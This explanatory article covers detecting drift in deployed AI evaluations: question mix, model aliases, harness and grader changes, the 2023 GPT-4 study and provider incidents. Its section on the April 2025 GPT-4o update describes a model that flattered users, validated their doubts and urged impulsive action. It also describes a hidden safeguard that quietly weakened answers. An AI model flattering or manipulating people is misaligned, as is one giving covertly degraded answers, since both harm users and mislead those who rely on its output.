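# Detecting drift in continuously running AI evaluations when the model, its provider and the grader can all change

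## What can change in a continuously running evaluation

A continuous evaluation repeatedly scores an AI system after its release, on live user traffic or a fixed set of test questions, so that the people responsible for it notice when something changes. Most developers now also test before release, but under controlled conditions, and real users do things that no tester thought of. A language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's text, can also answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons to keep measuring. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists detecting drift, meaning change over time, among the field's open challenges. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before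 it hurts the business* cites a 2025 survey in which only 48% of organisations reported monitoring their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

An evaluation score depends on several parts, often owned by different companies, and each part can change while the others stay the same. A change in the score alone therefore doesn't show what caused it.

### From a customer's question to a point on a chart

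Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from a vendor. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. Before sending her message to the model, the retailer's software adds the system prompt (standing instructions, including the refund policy), the earlier turns of the conversation and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. This software, together with its settings and its handling of memory, is the harness. The model returns either a reply or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model returns a reply.

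That night another program sends the day's conversations to a grader, which scores the system's outputs. A grader can be code, a person or, very often, another language model, which many papers call a judge. This retailer uses a model from a second vendor. The grader receives the transcript and a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Under one such rubric, in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the grader gives a verdict on whether the assistant completed the task and a separate mark from 1 to 5 for communication. The possible verdicts include "appropriately transferred", for an assistant that rightly handed the customer to a human. The grader must also hold the assistant only to information that the assistant could see.

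Code can do part of the grading. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an example in which an assistant handles a refund. Code checks that the database records a processed refund and that the assistant verified the customer's identity. A model grader checks whether the reply showed empathy and was based on the actual refund policy.

The retailer turns each verdict into a pass or a fail, and the dashboard shows the share that passed, for example 82% of 500 conversations. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a similar setup as current practice, with an on-call team that is paged when the average falls. Some companies track other measures alongside the pass rate. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), for example, includes the share of requests that customers settle without a human agent.

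Five things can change the score in a continuously running evaluation: the mix of questions, the model, the harness, the grader, and people's idea of a good answer. Business writing usually divides drift into "data drift", a change in the inputs, and "concept drift", a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. TechTarget's example of data drift is a chatbot that once handled up to 70% of queries alone but now passes almost half to staff because the product range has changed. These two categories suit a company that trained its own model and checks it against known outcomes, but they leave no obvious place for changes to a model or grader that another company runs. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about the older literature and adds document retrieval, tools, user feedback and refusal policies to the list of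 things that can drift.

### The mix of questions

Some of the retailer's conversations are easy ("where is my parcel?") and others are hard (a disputed refund on a discontinued product). During the baseline, the reference period with which the team compares later scores, 80% of conversations were easy. The assistant passed 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, so the dashboard showed 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 50 = 82%. Then the retailer shipped a faulty batch of kettles, and the share of easy conversations dropped to 60%. The dashboard then showed 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 50 = 74%, even though the assistant was just as good as before and still passed 90% of easy conversations and 50% of hard ones.

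The overall figure cannot distinguish this from a real decline. The two pass rates can:

| What happened | Easy share | Easy pass rate | Hard pass rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| More hard questions, same assistant | 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Same questions, assistant worse on easy ones | 80% | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Same questions, assistant worse on hard ones | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
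| Fewer hard questions, assistant worse on them | 87% | 90% | 30% | 82% |

The bottom row is the worst case because no one is alerted. The assistant's failure rate on hard questions has risen from 50% to 70%, but a week with few disputes hides the increase.

The same arithmetic gives a general formula. The change in the overall score is the sum of two terms:

- for each group, the change in its share times its old pass rate, added up over the groups;
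- for each group, its new share times the change in its pass rate, added up over the groups.

For the faulty kettles, the first term is −0.20 × 90 + 0.20 × 50 = −8 points and the second is zero. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) defines this split for any measure of error, calling the first term covariate shift and the second outcome shift, and then searches for subgroups with a large decline. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same idea of comparing old and new performance under one common mix of cases to find out whether performance has changed.

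Pooling results across topics can also hide a small decline in one of them. Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic, with a cheap grader scoring every item and a better one scoring a sample. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, whether the better grader scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, while one that tracked each topic separately caught the decline at the same sampling rates.

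The formula works only if the questions are grouped correctly. If the "hard" questions become harder, their pass rate falls and the formula counts the drop as a decline in the assistant's performance. A question about a product that did not exist during the baseline period has no baseline pass rate for comparison.

### The model, the harness and the grader

When the pass rate falls within a group, the formula can't show why, because a worse model, a bad edit to the harness and a stricter grader all change its second term.

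The retailer chooses its model by name, which is either a snapshot or an alias. The provider presents a snapshot as fixed, and its name traditionally includes a date. An alias may be pointed to a newer model at any time. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the undated name `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is also an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, also undated, is a snapshot. Even a snapshot fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the provider can still change the software that runs the model.

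The retailer owns the harness, so in principle it knows when the harness changes. In practice, a colleague may edit the system prompt without telling anyone who watches the dashboard. Changes to a model's surroundings can more than double its score, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the grading marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that some were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the harness.

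The grader is also a model accessed through a provider, so everything about snapshots and aliases applies to it too. Teams also replace graders on purpose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes teams keeping the prompts and the pass threshold, swapping in the newer model and treating the swap as an upgrade. The dashboard then plots scores from the old and new graders as one continuous line, as if a single grader had produced them.

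Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that a fixed grader may agree well with people on one stream of conversations and badly on another. They tested this on 600 German–English e-commerce conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After they shifted the distribution of human scores in the stream, repeatedly rewriting the grader's prompt could restore its accuracy, though no single rewriting method or schedule was best everywhere. They gave the grader human ratings for every conversation, which no retailer has. The faulty kettles may therefore distort the results both by changing the shares in the formula and because the grader may be less accurate on disputes than on parcels. The separate pass rates in the table above also depend on the grader's accuracy on each group.

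### People's idea of a good answer

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's grading criteria as they grade outputs. The study observed nine practitioners setting up automatic graders, who could not fully write down their criteria in advance. Reading and grading the outputs changed their minds about what counted as good, and some went back and changed grades they had already given.

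People can reject more answers over time even when the models they are judging stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The analysis kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs drew enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across all fourteen. During 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner.

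Harder questions could produce the same pattern, and the public log contains no question text, only labels such as language and difficulty. After adjusting for those labels, the rise is still 1.63 points a month, and on easy English questions with a single exchange it is 1.30. It also appears when Chen and colleagues compare votes from the same network address, which is how the log identifies voters. Unannounced changes in how vendors served the models could also contribute, but the rise appears in pairs of models with published, unchanging weights too. The direction looks solid, but the exact rate is specific to one website in a period when better models arrived every few months. A retailer's customers may raise their demands more slowly than people who compare chatbots for fun.

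A change of this kind appears late on the retailer's dashboard because the rubric doesn't change when customers' expectations rise. The score can stay at 82% until someone rewrites the rubric to match the latest complaints, even as customers grow less happy with the same answers.

### What a fixed test set holds still

Besides using live traffic, the retailer can ask the assistant the same few hundred test questions every night. Anthropic similarly recommends continuing to run a set of tasks to catch drift once an assistant passes nearly all of them.

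Of the five sources of change, a fixed test set controls only the mix of questions. Even the questions can change in conversations of several turns, because another language model often plays the customer and that model can change. The test is meant to detect a change of model, but a change of grader also moves the score. The effect of a harness change depends on whether the nightly test and the live assistant share the same harness. If they do, a bad edit shows up in both scores. If the test has its own copy, an engineer can break the live assistant while the test score stays level. The test also keeps its original written standard for a good answer while customers' expectations change.

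Scoring both live traffic and a fixed test set helps narrow down the cause of a drop. If only the live score falls, the likely causes are a change in the mix of questions or in a part of the harness that only live traffic passes through. If both scores fall, the cause is more likely to be the model, the shared harness or the grader. But a fixed set doesn't cover a product launched last week, and Anthropic warns that such tests create false confidence when they stop resembling real use.

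### False alarms and delay

With 500 conversations a day, a pass rate of 82% typically varies by about 1.7 points by chance. A fall to 74% is far outside that range, but most real declines are smaller, and the retailer needs a rule for detecting them. Xie describes a general form for such rules, which compute a statistic from the scores so far and raise an alarm the first time it crosses a threshold. The threshold affects both how often false alarms occur, meaning alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

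Reducing false alarms makes real drops slower to detect. If the retailer raises an alarm whenever a day's score is at least two points below baseline, chance alone will trigger it about one day in eight, and the on-call team will learn to ignore it. With a five-point margin, chance triggers it about once in a year and a half. But if the assistant then gets three points worse, most daily scores will still be above the alarm threshold, and detection will take about a week on average, or some 3,500 conversations. Averaging scores over several days reduces noise but also delays detection. Checking every hour may catch the drop sooner, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, which ordinary significance tests don't account for.

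Scoring each group of conversations separately makes drift harder to distinguish from noise. Only 100 of the 500 conversations are hard ones, and their pass rate varies by about five points from day to day. The score that would reveal a decline on hard questions is therefore also the noisiest on the dashboard. Grading more conversations would reduce the noise but cost more money.

Any team in the retailer's position has to ask whether anything changed and whether it can trust the grader to show it. A careful threshold helps only with the first question. If the grader changes, the score will move even when the assistant is the same. If the grader makes the same mistakes as the assistant, it will pass the assistant's wrong answers and the chart will stay flat.

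## GPT-4 in 2023 and what a model's version name promises

By early summer 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Some suspected OpenAI of lowering its quality to save computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws. Both sides relied mostly on impressions until July, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported large differences between the answers of an older and a newer GPT-4. Both versions were given the same questions and scored by the same rules, so the differences came from the model, but many readers drew the wrong conclusion from them.

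### What the study measured

OpenAI offered developers two dated snapshots of GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June. Chen and colleagues sent both the same prompts, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.1. They did the same with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. The first version of their paper had four tasks. The version of October 2023 has eight, with these results for GPT-4:

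| Task | What counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 numbers) | correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| How many happy numbers are in this range? (500 ranges) | correct count | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | any opinion given | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy coding problems (50) | code runs as returned and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
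| Questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups | exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | exact match | about 25% | 27.4% |

(To test whether a number is happy, replace it with the sum of the squares of its digits and repeat. If the result eventually reaches 1, the number is happy. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

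Some scores rose and others fell, and GPT-3.5's often moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's score on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed, because average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old errors and made more new ones. Some answers change by chance, which the team measured by running the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. This changed 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% changed, far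 more than chance explains.

### A test on which "yes" was always right

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to the first version of the paper, which tested whether models could identify prime numbers using 500 numbers that were all prime. A model that cannot tell primes from composites would score 100% on this test if it always answered "yes" and 0% if it always answered "no".

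Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June GPT-4 almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. The apparent sharp drop in GPT-4's accuracy and the apparent sharp rise in GPT-3.5's were both changes of default answer, and the researchers judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

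They also read the March model's working. For 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to try, up to 139, then answered that the number was prime without showing any division. The June model showed no working, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it mattered little, because the March model's working only looked like a check.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the new test, giving the same answer every time scores 50%, and the June GPT-4 scored 51.1%. The breakdown of its errors implies that it was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes.

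The March version's 84.0% on the new test may not reflect real skill, because these composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A rule that answers "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for everything else would also score about 84%. Some of the paper's examples fit the rule: the March model got 16,450 and 9,175 right but wrongly claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The match doesn't prove that the model worked this way, but the score can't rule it out either. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the model's answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound.

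The happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues also added later, is better evidence that writing out the steps helped GPT-4 answer correctly. When the prompt asked only for the count, the March version was right 27.0% of the time and the June version 32.0%. When it asked for reasoning first, the March version's accuracy rose to 83.6% and the June version's only to 35.2%. The March replies averaged 2,164 characters and the June replies 10, because the June version had stopped writing out the steps.

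### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main point was a distinction between capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour, what it does in response to a particular one. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. That takes months for the largest models, and developers don't repeat it for an update. Fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users, is cheap enough to repeat regularly and can bring out or suppress capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected updates to change behaviour a great deal and capabilities very little. (Developers now put much more effort into the later stages of training, so this expectation is probably weaker today.)

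The coding task is the clearest example. In June, GPT-4 began to put formatting marks around its code, which make it display properly in a chat window. Chen and colleagues sent each reply unedited to LeetCode, which tests solutions automatically, and the marks stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The later version of the paper includes that check. With the extra text removed, the June model passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March model, so a monitor scoring the unedited replies would have reported a collapse when the model had in fact improved.

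Formatting can also make an improvement look too large. The Wikipedia task ran on LangChain, a software framework that required replies in a fixed format. In one case the March GPT-4 found the right answer, but LangChain couldn't parse the reply and returned an error. Some of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore have come from better formatting rather than better research.

In another test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June model still used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter.

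Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a company whose software reads those brackets would take little comfort in knowing that the model could still do the task. The distinction matters more when someone has to fix the problem, because a new prompt or a line of code may fix a change in behaviour, while a lost capability calls for a different model. They found no evidence of lost capability, which is weaker than showing that none was lost. To show that no capability was lost on the happy numbers, someone would have to find a prompt that brought the June model back to its March score. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor listed prompt sensitivity, or whether a score reflects the model or the wording of the prompt, as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models.

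A better test set would have contained equal numbers of primes and hard composites, scored separately. It would have included each question in several wordings, one of them requiring written steps, and repeated each one to measure chance variation. A changed default answer would then raise the score on one kind of number and lower it on the other, whereas a lost capability would lower the score under every wording. For code, the test set would have recorded separately whether the reply followed the format and whether the program worked.

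### What a version name fixes

Anyone who knew the snapshots' names could see that the model Chen and colleagues measured had changed. Developers who specified `gpt-4-0314` kept getting the March model after OpenAI released `gpt-4-0613`, but those who used the alias `gpt-4` had no such guarantee. The names didn't indicate what had changed, and Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story.

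Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, but `gpt-4-0314` remained available for three years. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut it down on 26 March 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the last day for `gpt-4-0613`. Chen and colleagues published all the responses they collected, but ordinary customers can no longer test both models on new questions.

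OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants such as `gpt-5.3-codex`. For models with "preview" in the name, notice may be as short as two weeks. OpenAI says it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also plans to shut down its Evals platform, where customers could run tests like the retailer's nightly one, on 30 November 2026.

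These notice periods apply to retirement, but a model can change in other ways. In a 2025 copy of its API reference, OpenAI tells developers to expect changes in how a model responds to prompts from one snapshot to the next, and classes these changes as backwards-compatible. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a single user claimed that the company had moved some audio aliases to new models without saying so. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and for developers, without giving it a new number.

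Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and gives each new version a new ID. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to use dated names in live products. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. After retirement, requests return an error instead of going to a newer model. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` and did so on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the name. Google and Amazon, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own retirement dates on their platforms.

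In late 2025, Google's documentation for its Gemini models made a similar distinction between stable names, which usually kept referring to the same model, and names ending in `-latest`, which switched to a new model with each release. Google promised two weeks' notice by email before each switch.

Anthropic says it may still update the software around a snapshot, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next piece of text). It says such an update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently. Anthropic's newer models also reject the low temperature setting that Chen and colleagues used, so evaluators can no longer use it to reduce chance variation in those models' responses.

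A retailer that pins its assistant to a snapshot avoids changes to the model's weights for a limited time. Under its current schedule, Anthropic generally guarantees that a model will be available for about a year after release. After that, the retailer needs a new model and a new baseline, and the same applies to any grader it rents.

### When another model answers

Another model can also answer a request made under one model's name. Several of Anthropic's current models run behind safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests for risks such as help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the Claude apps send a flagged request to a less capable model by default, though some requests get no answer. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The checks cover everything the model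 reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

For developers who use the API, the interface through which programs call a model, the default is a refusal. Another model answers only if the developer has set up a fallback, and the response then names the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes several details that could distort an automated evaluation:

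- A refusal arrives as a normal, successful response. If it comes before any output, the content is empty, and a careless harness would score it as a wrong answer.
- After one fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those later replies lack the marker that shows a switch, though they still carry the answering model's name.
- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead. The same test can therefore get a different score on a busy day.

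An evaluator needs to record the model name in each response as well as the one in the request. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets testers specify which fallback models a run may use.

A model's name can refer to more than one set of weights, and two names can refer to the same set. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Their scores are broadly similar where Fable 5's classifiers don't trigger. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 scores about the same as the older Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's classifiers pass those requests to Opus 4.8.

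When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had a safeguard that applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective, which it could do by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small number of weights.

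Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Within two days Anthropic reversed the decision and apologised. The company explained, in a passage Willison reproduces, that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false positives. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, and developers get a reason for each refusal.

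Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected answer had changed from a pass to a fail, the pass rate over all traffic would have fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. But a laboratory that tested Fable 5 on chip design could have received weakened answers to most of its questions, presumably still under Fable's name. The safeguard was hidden from evaluators as well as from people who might try to get around it.

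### What EU law requires a provider to disclose

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to write documentation for companies that build the models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also include at least the items listed in Annex XII, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. Providers may protect trade secrets, and most open-source models are exempt.

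The article does not mention small updates or set a threshold for what counts as a change, and it does not require a provider to announce an update in advance or keep the old version running. An update like GPT-4's in June 2023 could leave almost every item in Annex XII unchanged, so a provider could argue that its documentation was still current. The better argument for a duty to disclose rests on the words "capabilities and limitations". If a model stops answering three-quarters of the survey questions it used to answer, the old description no longer gives a good understanding of it. The description would probably still be adequate after a change that only capitalised a letter, even if that change broke a customer's software.

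The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model's life cycle, so the provider must keep its documentation current through each update. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to revising their documentation after relevant changes, including updated versions of the same model. Both the guidelines and the Code concern documentation, and a customer may read the revised version only after its own evaluation scores have changed.

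## Three changes that passed their providers' own checks

Customers often hear about a model update late or not at all, so they rely on the tests that the provider ran before releasing it. Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic released changes that passed those tests but made a product worse. The main evidence is the companies' own reports, which are unusually detailed, though each company chose what to include.

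### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the update had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

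The last stage of training for OpenAI's updates is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

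Suppose a user writes that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles. One reply asks about his savings, and another calls him brave. The main signal gives the cautious reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the cautious reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

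Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, scoring the model's answers to stored prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

The two results agreed because neither could show the problem. OpenAI's release checks included no offline test for sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to collect more thumbs-up votes should do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad. The A/B test therefore partly repeated a measurement that OpenAI had already used in training, and adding more users would only have made that measurement more precise.

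Staff testers came closer to finding the fault than the tests did. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, and some said this one felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its good test results than to a few testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative.

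Acting on testers' impressions would also hold back some updates that are fine. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates, so we can't tell how reliably those doubts predict a bad update.

### Three serving faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the software that runs the models degraded some responses in August and early September 2025. Pinning a snapshot did not protect customers, because the faults were outside the model's weights.

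| Fault | Start | Fix | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 |
| The most likely next word could disappear | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

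The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many.

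The stray characters came from a setting meant to make Google's chips run faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then discards the unlikely ones and draws at random from the rest. On Google's hardware, this calculation is spread over many chips, and some steps used less precise numbers than others. The steps could therefore give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes left out of the draw. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

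In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Its behaviour also depended on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

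Before releasing changes like these, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the models, and gave each change to a small "canary" group first. It gives several reasons these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can pass a run that contained one. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Anthropic tested its systems regularly, but it did not test continuously on the live servers, where a routing fault shows up.

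The small share of affected requests made detection even harder. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, that would have lowered the overall pass rate by 0.16 points. The retailer's daily score in the earlier example varies by about 1.7 points by chance. Even in the worst hour, the overall pass rate would have dropped by 3.2 points.

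Some users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month, when it opened an investigation. When reports jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change in load balancing. Many users were still getting normal answers, so the reports contradicted one another. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took another two weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

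### Claude Code in March and April 2026

By early March 2026, users were complaining about Claude Code again. The tool consists of a Claude model and a harness that lets the model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the same models through it every night would have seen no decline.

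On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers by default. Its tests had detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. An average over "most tasks" may also be a poor guide to the long, difficult jobs for which some programmers use the tool.

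The second change, on 26 March, applied to sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, to make resuming cheaper and faster, but a bug caused the program to delete it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

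This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, so a test that started a new session and finished within an hour could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

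Each deletion also stopped the servers from reusing stored work from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of reused work per session might have shown the fault more clearly than any quality score.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time to see what each one did. One evaluation showed that the length instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

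Anthropic does not name that evaluation or give its margin of error. When a team runs many evaluations, one will often show a drop by chance. Finding the same drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models are closely related and presumably answered the same questions. Removing the line took little effort, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

### Why the decline looked like noise

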